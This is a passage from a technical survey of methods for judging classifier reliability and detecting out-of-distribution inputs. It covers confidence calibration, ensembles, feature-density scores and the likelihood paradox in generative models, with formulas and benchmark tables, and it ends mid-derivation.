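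*G4Seg* (2025) corrects the segmentation instead of only warning that it may be wrong. It starts with a rough mask and uses it to steer a diffusion model's attention, the mechanism that links parts of the image to each other and to words. While the model denoises the photograph, *G4Seg* calculates how likely each pixel is to belong to the object and updates the mask.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, sometimes describe objects that aren't there. *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model on 1.3 million partly synthetic examples to detect errors in its own text and rewrite doubtful passages. The model reduced such false descriptions by up to 12% more than the best existing methods on one benchmark and up to 34% more on another. The method doesn't regenerate the image, and it changes the predictor, whereas a separate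 verifier would leave the predictor unchanged.

*DreamRealm* (2026) regenerates images for a purpose other than verifying predictions. It takes a photograph, a question, the correct answer and a model's wrong answer, and edits or redraws the photograph until the wrong answer becomes true. For many questions, a checking model answers from the new image, without being given the intended answer, to confirm that the edit worked. Because the process requires the correct answer at the start, it can't detect errors when a model is in use. A verifier would have to work without that answer, perhaps by measuring how much of the photograph must change to make the model's answer true.

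## Reading reliability from the classifier itself

While producing a label, a classifier also computes a good deal of evidence about the label's reliability. In-model uncertainty methods use this evidence instead of a second model. The argument for them is that a user needs to know whether this particular classifier is wrong, and a model of the images alone contains no information about the classifier.

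Even a verifier that receives the predicted label doesn't receive the classifier's probabilities, so it can't take into account that "dog" beat "cat" by only 51% to 49%. A perfect generative model wouldn't need those probabilities, because it could calculate the probability of every label with Bayes' rule, but real ones are much weaker. The simplest conditional flows that Fetaya and colleagues trained classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, whereas the classifier used by Hendrycks and Gimpel reached about 95%. A classifier's training concentrates on the differences between labels, so its uncertainty may be better evidence about a label than a likelihood that depends mostly on irrelevant pixels.

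### Confidence and temperature

The simplest score is MSP, s(x) = max_k p(y = k|x). It can be badly wrong as a probability and still rank inputs usefully. The digit classifier used by Hendrycks and Gimpel was 91% confident on average when given noise, but most real digits got even higher confidence, so MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 90%. MSP did worse when the new inputs resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% for detecting words from tweets but only 61% for words from blogs.

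A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Formally, P(ŷ = y | confidence = p) = p for every p. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

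The loss function may explain why large networks become overconfident. Training minimises −log p(y|x) for the correct label y, so once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one run, Guo and colleagues saw test error fall from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same test images rose.

Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number T. In the form given by *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), it divides every logit by T before applying the softmax:

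p_T(y = k|x) = exp(f_k(x)/T) / Σᵣ exp(f_r(x)/T)

Engineers choose the temperature T that minimises the loss on held-out labelled images, without changing the network's weights. If one of ten logits exceeds the other nine by 5, its label gets 94% of the probability at T = 1 and 58% at T = 2. Changing T never changes the top label. With only two labels, it can't change the ranking of images by confidence either, so the AUROC stays the same. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out and test images come from the same distribution, so a well-chosen T doesn't guarantee reliable confidence on an image from outside that distribution, such as a picture of a violin.

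### Disagreement between runs and between networks

Dropout normally switches off random units only during training, but Monte Carlo dropout (the MC-Dropout in Raonić and colleagues' wave experiment) also does so in use, and compares the outputs ŷ₁, …, ŷ_M of M runs. For a network that predicts a single number, Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, give these estimates of the mean and the variance:

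ȳ = (1/M) Σ ŷ_m

Var(y) ≈ 1/τ + (1/M) Σ ŷ_m² − ȳ²

The constant 1/τ represents noise in the data and is the same for every input, so only the spread of the runs affects the ranking. Gal and Ghahramani justify the method by showing that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a distribution over possible weights instead of a single best set. They trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii and had them predict a value far beyond the data. The prediction made no sense with or without Monte Carlo dropout, but with it the runs varied widely, which indicated that the prediction was unreliable.

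The networks in a deep ensemble start their training from different random weights, and the ensemble's prediction p̄ is the average of their probabilities. The entropy H[p] = −Σ p_k log p_k measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the labels, and the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H[p̄(y|x)] = (1/M) Σ H[p_m(y|x)] + I(x)

The average entropy of the individual networks measures ambiguity in the label, also called aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I(x), measures how much the networks disagree. This disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data.

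Suppose two networks each give "cat" and "dog" 50% for a blurred photograph. The total entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it from ambiguity. For another image, one network gives "cat" 99% and the other gives "dog" 99%. The average is again 50% for each label and the total is still 0.69 nats, but now 0.64 of it comes from disagreement between the networks.

This example also shows a weakness of relying on one network. Each network is far more certain about the second image than about the first, although the second is the one their training left undetermined. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. If two images have the same total entropy and the ensemble disagrees more about one of them, at least one member must give that image lower entropy than the other. The proof is by subtraction, since more disagreement leaves less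 of the total for the members' own entropies.

### Distance in feature space

The features e(x) are the numbers in a network's last layer before the logits. The Mahalanobis score that Lee and colleagues proposed compares them with the average features μ_c of each class, using a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. Li and colleagues write it as

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

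The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where features normally vary a lot. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance if the variance in that direction is 4, but adds 16 if the variance is 0.25.

The table shows what each method requires.

| Method | Needs | Works on a finished classifier? | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Output probabilities | Yes | One run |
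| Temperature scaling | Logits, held-out labelled images | Yes | One run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Dropout during training | Only if it was trained with dropout | Several runs |
| Deep ensemble | Several trained networks | Only after training more networks | One run per network |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features, labelled training images | Yes | One run |

An ensemble can leave a trained classifier unchanged and use additional networks only to detect disagreement. These networks are then also separately trained verifiers, but they are discriminative rather than generative.

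### Fitting a generative model to the features

The Mahalanobis score is, apart from constants, the log-density of the classifier's features under a Gaussian centred on the nearest class. It therefore already contains a small generative model, an idea other researchers have built on. This approach is a compromise between reading reliability from the classifier and training a separate generative model, because it measures how typical an input is using a generative model of the classifier's features.

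Shao and colleagues give two reasons for modelling features instead of pixels. Features have far fewer dimensions, and they contain information about the classifier. After training a classifier on CIFAR-100, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model (GMM) to the features of the training images:

p(e) = Σₖ πₖ N(e; μₖ, Σₖ)

Each of the K Gaussians has a weight πₖ, a centre μₖ and its own spread in each dimension. Fitting them requires no labels, so the Gaussians need not correspond to classes. In the experiments, K was 100 or 1,000.

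On test images, the mixture separated the classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes with a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻¹³, compared with 8.58 × 10⁻⁵ for the PixelCNN trained on pixels. These p-values support modelling features, but they are a poor guide to how useful the score is. If the test covered all 10,000 test images, they would correspond to AUROCs of only about 55% and 53%. The test probably used a smaller sample, because MSP usually does far better than 55% on this task, and the published curves show the mixture performing about as well as calibrated confidence on one network.

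That network was a Wide ResNet with an accuracy of 80.22%. On a DenseNet with an accuracy of 72.76%, the mixture did worse than calibrated confidence. Shao and colleagues suggest that the weaker network was less overconfident, which made its confidence more reliable. For ordinary mistakes, then, a generative model of the features was no better than dividing the logits by a constant. More flexible density models, a VAE and a normalizing flow, did worse than the mixture when fitted to the same features.

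The mixture was more useful for other failures. It detected adversarial examples with an AUROC between 76% and 100%, depending on the attack and the network, while scores based on logits were unreliable. The table shows its AUROC (%) for OOD images.

| OOD images | Network | GMM on features | Mahalanobis distance | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | DenseNet | 95.7 | 94.4 | 80.6 |
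| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 81.4 | 75.9 | 78.6 |
| TinyImageNet | DenseNet | 96.8 | 95.3 | 74.0 |
| TinyImageNet | Wide ResNet | 85.0 | 80.4 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DenseNet | 93.2 | 94.5 | 85.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wide ResNet | 87.3 | 79.3 | 86.0 |

The PixelCNN reached 82.1% on TinyImageNet but only 20.2% on SVHN and 0.7% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Averaged over the three datasets, the mixture beat calibrated confidence by 15 points on the DenseNet but by only 2 on the more accurate Wide ResNet, so a better classifier evidently doesn't always have better features for this purpose. On the DenseNet, the same density was much better than confidence at detecting unfamiliar images but worse at detecting mistakes on familiar ones.

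### Using density for novelty and entropy for ambiguity

Mukhoti and colleagues assign these two tasks to different signals. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), fits one Gaussian per class to the features and adds them up, weighted by how common each class is:

q(e) = Σ_y q(e|y) q(y)

A low density means that the input is unfamiliar, so the user shouldn't trust the label or its probability. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax shows whether the label is ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues show that a single Gaussian mixture usually can't measure both unfamiliarity and ambiguity well, because the parameters that best describe the features differ from those that give the best-calibrated labels.

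They demonstrated the difference with a version of MNIST that includes ambiguous digits. Softmax entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, but for pictures of clothes it could take any value. Feature density separated the clothes from the digits but not the ambiguous digits from the clear ones, so it may give no warning when a classifier confuses an ambiguous 4 with a 9. The DDU implementation in *probly* (2026), a software toolkit for uncertainty estimation, reflects this division. It uses softmax entropy rather than density for selective prediction, where a system answers only the cases it is likely to get right.

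Density can reveal a new input only if the network gives it unusual features. In feature collapse, the network maps unfamiliar images to the same features as familiar ones. To prevent this, Mukhoti and colleagues train the network so that distances between features stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(e(x₁), e(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

They combine residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. Suppose a block computes x + g(x), where g multiplies distances by at most c < 1. The distance between two inputs after the block is then between 1 − c and 1 + c times the distance before it, so the block can't map different inputs to the same point. Whole networks satisfy this condition only approximately. The input distance d(x₁, x₂) also doesn't measure differences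 in meaning, so images of a cat and a dog in the same pose may be close together before they enter the network.

The table compares AUROCs (in per cent) for detecting OOD images. The ensembles have five networks each, or three for ImageNet. ImageNet-O is a set of images chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers.

| Training data and OOD data | Softmax entropy | DDU density | Ensemble, total entropy | Ensemble, disagreement |
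|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 94.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 88.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 81.5 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 50.7 | 59.4 | 51.2 | 55.5 |

DDU matches the ensembles with a single network and a single run. But it requires retraining the classifier with spectral normalisation, so it loses the main practical advantage of feature density. The special training does seem to matter. With VGG-16, which has neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation, DDU's AUROC on ImageNet-O was 51.7%, compared with 56.6% for ensemble disagreement.

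### Diffusion models trained on features

A diffusion model can describe more complicated distributions than a few Gaussians. Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, trained one on the features of a finished segmentation network, which divides an image into small patches and computes a list of features for each. Training took about five hours on one graphics card. To score the features e of a patch, their method DOoD adds random noise ε:

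e_t = √α_t · e + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The diffusion model estimates the noise from e_t, and the score is the negative cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true noise. For familiar features, the two should point in nearly the same direction, so the score should be close to −1. For unfamiliar features, the estimate should be worse and the score higher. DOoD adds up the scores for 25 small amounts of noise, giving more weight to larger amounts, and averages the result with a confidence score from the segmentation network's logits. It doesn't reconstruct an image, so all the steps can run in parallel.

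The diffusion model processes each patch alone. Replacing it with a U-Net, the usual architecture for images, lowered average precision (roughly the area under the precision-recall curve) on a set of road scenes from 84.7% to 67.3%. A U-Net also receives the neighbouring patches, which Galesso and colleagues believe lets it fill in the interior of an unfamiliar object correctly. Verifiers that regenerate pixels have the same problem when the generator can copy what it should be testing.

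The complete method reached 89.1% on these road scenes, compared with 85.6% for a nearest-neighbour search in similar features. On another road dataset, where the unfamiliar objects are small, the nearest-neighbour search reached 66.2% and DOoD at most 64.4%. All these tests involve finding objects outside the known classes, so they don't show whether DOoD would detect a wrong label on an object from a known class.

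Researchers have begun to apply the same ideas to language models. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trained a diffusion model on a language model's internal activations and suggested, as future work, using high loss to flag unusual activations. Detectors trained directly on activations have produced mixed results. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) found that a small model's activations while reading an article could be used to predict how much false content its summary would contain. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that such detectors failed to transfer even between similar question-answering tasks, and that no method was consistently best.

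### Why an unfamiliar input can look familiar

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's features and outputs are the wrong evidence for detecting OOD inputs, no matter how a method uses them. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The classifier had not needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats. A generative model trained on the same images may have an advantage here, because it must reproduce a cat's whole face, including details that the classifier can ignore.

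To estimate how much such overlap matters in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both ImageNet and OOD images. Even with OOD examples to learn from, which detectors normally lack, it couldn't fully separate the two groups. Its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes absent from ImageNet, stayed below 95% even with features from the largest network, which was trained on images from across the internet. They call the gap to 100% irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one misses.

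Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. Detection with Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points on average when Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for the OOD dataset being tested. But the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others, and a developer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

Scores based on the output probabilities have a different problem, because they measure uncertainty about the label, which is not the same as novelty. A photograph with several ImageNet objects gets an uncertain label even though it is an ordinary ImageNet photograph. Uncertainty scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were often very confident about pictures of striped textures, which fit none of the ImageNet classes. Across 14 networks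 and three OOD datasets, MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure disagreement instead, but disagreement shrinks as training data grow. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, every network in an ensemble might learn the same boundary between them and give an airplane the same label, even though the airplane would be just as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues tested this by making a network's last layer Bayesian, and found that the network's ability to detect OOD inputs fell towards that of an ordinary network as the training set grew.

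Combining the signals or retraining the classifier doesn't reliably solve these problems. Adding MSP to the Mahalanobis distance helped with textures but not consistently elsewhere. Training a network to be uncertain about a set of sample outliers improved detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10 points. Li and colleagues also took a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines and added a class for "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

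### What defenders can reply

The objection is about detecting OOD inputs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel treated as a separate problem from predicting errors. The difference matters for one of Li and colleagues' examples. They tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another on sentence pairs based on image captions, and about 95% of the pairs passed the uncertainty checks. But these pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so the model may have labelled many of them correctly, and flagging those would be a false alarm. This reply doesn't work for the dogs, because a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks labels every dog wrongly.

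For Mukhoti and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty should by definition be high for an input unlike any in the training set and fall once that input is added. This is the right behaviour for errors on familiar inputs, because more data should also make those errors rarer. For new classes, the objection holds in principle, but the experiment may overstate it because all the Bayesian variants shared one set of features and differed only in the last layer. The members of a deep ensemble each learn their own features, so their predictions can differ more.

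Features don't always overlap as badly as those of the cats and dogs. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) removed one class at a time from a collection of scanned documents, retrained a large pre-trained network without it, and then used the missing class as OOD data. The Mahalanobis distance detected the four missing classes with AUROCs from 86% to 94%. When memos were wrongly left in the training data, the AUROC for detecting them had been only 55.5%, so some reported failures of feature-based methods may be due to mistakes in the benchmark.

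Wide pre-training probably helps, as Li and colleagues accept, though some of the gain can come from having seen the supposedly new classes before. Several of their best networks had trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images. Balachandran's tests also showed a gap between detectors given no examples of the missing classes and a linear classifier trained on such examples. The classifier detected missing document classes with AUROCs from 96% to 99%. For one topic in a collection of newsgroup posts, such a classifier reached 88%, while every detector without examples stayed between 51% and 60%.

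## Does a low likelihood mean an unreliable prediction?

Likelihood scores are based on the reasoning that a network has seen few training examples where p(x) is low, so its predictions there deserve less trust. In 2018, however, researchers found that generative models can give unfamiliar images much higher likelihoods than the images they were trained on.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the normalizing flow Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihoods in bits per value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits, while SVHN house numbers averaged only 2.389. Over the 3,072 values of an image, this makes the average log-likelihood of the house numbers about 2,300 nats higher. A Glow trained on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST averaged 2.958 bits on new clothing images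 and 1.833 on MNIST digits.

Like the flows, VAEs and PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five flows made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would not have helped, because the house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout. A flow trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 photographs higher likelihoods.

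### Simple images score high

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the determinant in the flow's likelihood formula, because that term accounted for the house numbers' lead. They then trained a version of Glow in which the determinant is the same for every image, and the house numbers still came out ahead. For this version, a second-order approximation predicts the result. If two datasets have the same average image x₀, their average log-likelihoods differ by

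E_q[log p(x)] − E_p[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_q − Σ_p)}

In the expectation and in Σ_p, p stands for the training data. The letter q stands for the other dataset, and each Σ is a covariance matrix. The log-density curves downwards around x₀, so the dataset that varies less gets the higher likelihood. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but a smaller variance. Moving the pixels of either dataset towards mid-grey raised its likelihood. Images of a single colour needed only 0.589 bits per value.

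Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a more general formula, which they credit to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For in-distribution data P, OOD data Q and a model p_θ,

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

The entropy H is the average of −log density under a dataset's own distribution, so it is low for simple data. A likelihood detector works only if the left-hand side is positive. The term KL(Q‖p_θ) increases it by measuring the mismatch between the OOD data and the model, but the entropy difference can outweigh this term.

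In the 2018 measurements, a Glow trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits per value for new house numbers, about 0.33 fewer than the CIFAR-10 model needed for them. But house numbers are also simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs, by roughly 1.41 bits per value (3.464 − 2.057), so the CIFAR-10 model still needed about 1.08 fewer bits for house numbers than for photographs. Even a perfect model of the photographs, for which KL(P‖p_θ) is zero, could still rank the two datasets the wrong way round. The denoising errors of diffusion models can be split in a similar way, and they also favour house numbers because the images are simpler.

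Kim and Yoon tested this explanation by adding Gaussian noise to the house numbers alone, which raises their entropy. The AUROC rose from close to zero to nearly 100% once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01. That is less than 3 of the 256 brightness levels, so the house numbers would have looked almost the same to a person.

### Flows predict pixels from their neighbours

Entropy explains why simple images can score high, but not why a model trained on clothes describes digits so well in the first place. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found an answer in the layers of the flow. A coupling layer splits the image into two parts, a and b, and uses a to transform b:

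b′ = (b + t(a)) · exp(s(a))

The layer adds Σ s(a) to the log-likelihood, so training favours large values of s. But large values also magnify b + t(a), and the Gaussian at the end of the flow penalises large results. The layer can keep s large and avoid this penalty only if −t(a) predicts b accurately.

In the usual design, a and b alternate in a checkerboard pattern, which makes the prediction easy. A pixel surrounded by black pixels is probably black, whether the picture shows a shoe or a 7. Kirichenko and colleagues trained such a flow on pictures of clothes, and it also accurately predicted the missing pixels in pictures of digits.

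They then made each layer predict one half of the image from the other half. The first layer predicted the bottom half badly, but the later layers reproduced the halves of digits almost perfectly, although the flow had been trained only on images of clothes. This is possible because earlier layers store information about one half of the image in the other half, where later layers can recover it, which also works for almost any picture.

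Narrowing the networks that compute s and t made both shortcuts harder to use. The flow trained on clothes then correctly gave digits lower likelihoods than clothes, but a flow trained on CelebA faces still scored house numbers slightly above faces. Training a flow on features from a pre-trained classifier helped more. House numbers now scored below CIFAR-10 photographs on average, but with an AUROC of only 73%. There were 1,792 features, over half the number of pixel values, so high dimensionality can't be the whole explanation for the failure on pixels. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, later used diffusion models to reconstruct features from several layers of a network instead of pixels.

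Kirichenko and colleagues also proved that the training objective doesn't determine the density a model gives to images outside the training set. For any density model and any finite set of other images, a second model exists that gives every training image the same density as the first model does, but gives the other images arbitrarily high density. Both models have the same training loss, so which one training produces depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

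Diffusion models have the same problem as flows. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reported that an image's complexity strongly affects the likelihood that a diffusion model assigns to it, through the terms for small amounts of noise.

### The densest point may be untypical

A high density doesn't even imply that an input resembles the training data. Consider a standard Gaussian in D dimensions, with log-density

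log p(x) = −(D/2) log 2π − ½‖x‖²

The density is highest at the centre, where x = 0, but the region around it has so little volume that it contains almost no probability. The squared distance from the centre, ‖x‖², is the sum of D squared coordinates, each with an average of 1, so it is close to D for nearly every sample. With D = 3,072, about 95% of samples lie between 54.0 and 56.8 from the centre.

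The centre's log-density is D/2, or 1,536 nats, above that of an average sample, while the log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of only 39 nats. A verifier that flags low likelihoods would accept the centre as the most normal point. A constant grey image may likewise have a higher likelihood than typical photographs, despite being unlike them.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed testing whether an input belongs to the typical set, where most of the probability lies. For N inputs, the condition is

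|H + (1/N) Σ log p(xₙ)| ≤ ε

Since −H is the average log-likelihood of in-distribution data, the test flags inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as too low. A verifier usually has to check one prediction at a time, so N is usually 1.

Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on the property one measures. The centre of the Gaussian is atypical if one measures the norm, which is 0 there instead of about √D, but it looks typical if one measures the average of the coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly all samples. The formula above avoids an arbitrary choice of property by using the density, but density is not a fixed property of an input either.

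### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose a dataset describes squares whose sides are spread evenly between 1 and 10. The density of the side length is 1/9 throughout, so no square is more unusual than another. If the dataset records areas instead, the density at a square with side s is 1/9 divided by 2s, the rate at which area grows with s. The density is then 1/36 for a side of 2 and 1/162 for a side of 9, so the larger square looks 4.5 times less plausible than the smaller one, although the squares are the same.

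Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, made this the basis of a general objection. For any invertible re-expression f of the data, the change-of-variables formula used in normalizing flows gives

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Le Lan and Dinh argue that, because f loses no information, a sound anomaly detector with unlimited data should classify an input the same way before and after applying f. Neither density thresholds nor typicality tests do this. One choice of f makes the density equal to 1 everywhere, so neither method can tell inputs apart.

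They prove two stronger results. Changing a single coordinate can give the points almost any pattern of densities, including one that reverses the original ranking. In two or more dimensions, one can also swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly without changing the overall distribution. Knowing that the data follow a standard Gaussian is therefore not enough to identify the anomalies.

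Le Lan and Dinh also built an example with ordinary pixel colours. About one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. The black pixels occupy a region of colour space a thousand times as large as the white region, so the two groups have the same density. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but a density threshold flags only a rare dark grey that is hard to see against the black.

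The argument shows that when likelihood works, it does so partly because of the choice of coordinates, which developers seldom justify. Camera settings, image compression and resizing all affect that choice. The argument doesn't show that likelihood fails in any particular application. Image formats aren't designed to mislead verifiers, and a developer who always uses the same format gets a consistent ranking.

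### Repairs and what they assume

One repair compares two models. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that background detail dominates the likelihood, and scores an input by

r(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is a background model. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that p₀ learns from noisy copies of the training data, in which the background survives better than the objects. If the background and foreground are independent, each likelihood is the product of a background part and a foreground part. The background parts cancel if both models describe the background equally well, which leaves a comparison of the foregrounds.

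Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, correct for complexity directly. With L(x) as the size in bits of the losslessly compressed image, the corrected score can be written as

c(x) = log₂ p(x) + L(x)

This is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that needs L(x) bits for an image in effect assigns it a probability of 2^(−L(x)). If a general compressor needs 5.5 bits per value for a photograph and 3.5 for a house number, then with the likelihoods from 2018 the photograph scores 5.5 − 3.46 = 2.04 bits per value and the house number scores 3.5 − 2.39 = 1.11. The photograph now scores higher, which is the correct order.

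Ratios of densities have an important advantage. Re-expressing the data divides both densities by the same determinant, which then cancels. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that the denominator is a guess about how anomalies are distributed:

- A plain likelihood threshold corresponds to anomalies spread evenly over the chosen coordinates.
- The background model assumes that anomalies resemble noisy training data.
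- The complexity correction assumes that they resemble whatever the compressor handles well.

A typicality test instead assumes that anomalies have unusual likelihoods. As Kirichenko and colleagues note, it can't detect OOD data whose likelihoods fall in the same range as the training data's.

### How the repairs perform

Kim and Yoon compared these methods on ten pairs of datasets, using the same type of flow, ResFlow. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for seven of the pairs and the average over all ten.

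| Training data and OOD data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 2.6 | 85.1 | 79.4 | 88.7 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 1.6 | 44.6 | 80.0 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 63.5 | 70.2 | 62.5 | 36.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 88.0 | 97.2 | 88.1 | 77.0 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 96.4 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 18.3 | 57.4 | 60.8 |
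| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 97.9 | 8.7 | 34.1 | 96.9 |
| Average of ten pairs | 61.3 | 69.4 | 77.3 | 84.1 |

Every repair improves average performance but does worse than guessing on at least one pair of datasets. When the training data is MNIST, plain likelihood works almost perfectly, but the likelihood ratio and the complexity correction spoil the results. The typicality test avoids that failure but does badly when the training data is CIFAR-10 and the OOD images are CelebA faces, probably because many faces have likelihoods close to the CIFAR-10 average. A developer who doesn't know what inputs will arrive can't tell which repair to choose. The architecture also matters, since ResFlow largely separates clothes from digits, while the 2018 Glow model failed to.

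Kim and Yoon's own method, SPEM, averaged 98.3%, but most of this comes from another source. SPEM compares an input with the training images using the features of a pre-trained ResNet-152, takes the highest cosine similarity λ, and adds noise before computing the likelihood:

x′ = x + ε, with ε ~ N(0, ((1 − λ)α)² I)

The less familiar an input is to the ResNet, the more noise is added to it and the lower its likelihood. The similarity λ alone averaged 98.8%, slightly better than SPEM. A version that gave the flow only the noise, without the image, also did at least as well as SPEM on most pairs. The flow was then mainly measuring how much noise it had received.

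Kim and Yoon argue that likelihood still contributes when the similarity signal is weak. They drew random values of λ that separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 76%, and SPEM raised this to between 78% and 82%. But they trained the flow in this test on house numbers, where likelihood alone reaches more than 99%, so the added noise removed most of the information in the likelihood.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that the repairs are limited because they all reduce a model to one or a few numbers. Its method instead keeps the likelihoods from every node of a layered probabilistic model. But it evaluates batches of inputs, so it doesn't directly suit a verifier that must accept or flag a single prediction.

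### Data on which likelihood works

Most of the evidence for the paradox comes from images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a plain likelihood threshold on 47 tabular datasets. Its average AUROC was 85.8%, the best of 14 methods, compared with 83.6% for the runner-up. It ranked among the top two on 40% of the datasets.

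Kim and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Most of these datasets have fewer than 100 features, compared with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and the features are less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels. There are therefore fewer generic patterns that can raise the likelihood a flow assigns.

The claim that the paradox is rare also depends on how strictly it is defined. It counts only if most of the other methods outperform the likelihood and each one that does leads by a clear margin. On a yeast dataset, the likelihood's AUROC was below 50%, but this didn't count because only 7 of the 13 other methods did better and one of them led by just 0.0002. The high average AUROC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the definition.

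These results give some reason to trust likelihood for a predictor that works with a few dozen laboratory measurements, but less reason for one that works with weather maps or simulated flows, where neighbouring values are as closely related as neighbouring pixels in an image.

### What p(x) leaves out

Even in simple data, a density model may answer a different question from the one a detector needs to answer. Li and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input is OOD as

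p(OOD|x) / p(ID|x) = [p(x|OOD) / p(x|ID)] · [p(OOD) / p(ID)]

where ID means in-distribution. A generative model estimates p(x|ID), but p(x|OOD) is equally important, and nothing in the training data reveals it.

In their example, the in-distribution data follow N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data follow N(2,1). The points x = 2 and x = −2 have the same in-distribution density, 0.054, so a perfect density model treats them alike. But the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density is

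exp(−½(x − 2)² + ½x²) = exp(2x − 2)

This is about 7.4 at x = 2 and about 1/400 at x = −2. The best detector simply flags large values of x.

Now suppose that a model N(μ,1) supplies the likelihoods. For an in-distribution point X and an OOD point Y, the ranking is correct if X lies closer to μ than Y does, which means that

(Y − X)(Y + X − 2μ) > 0

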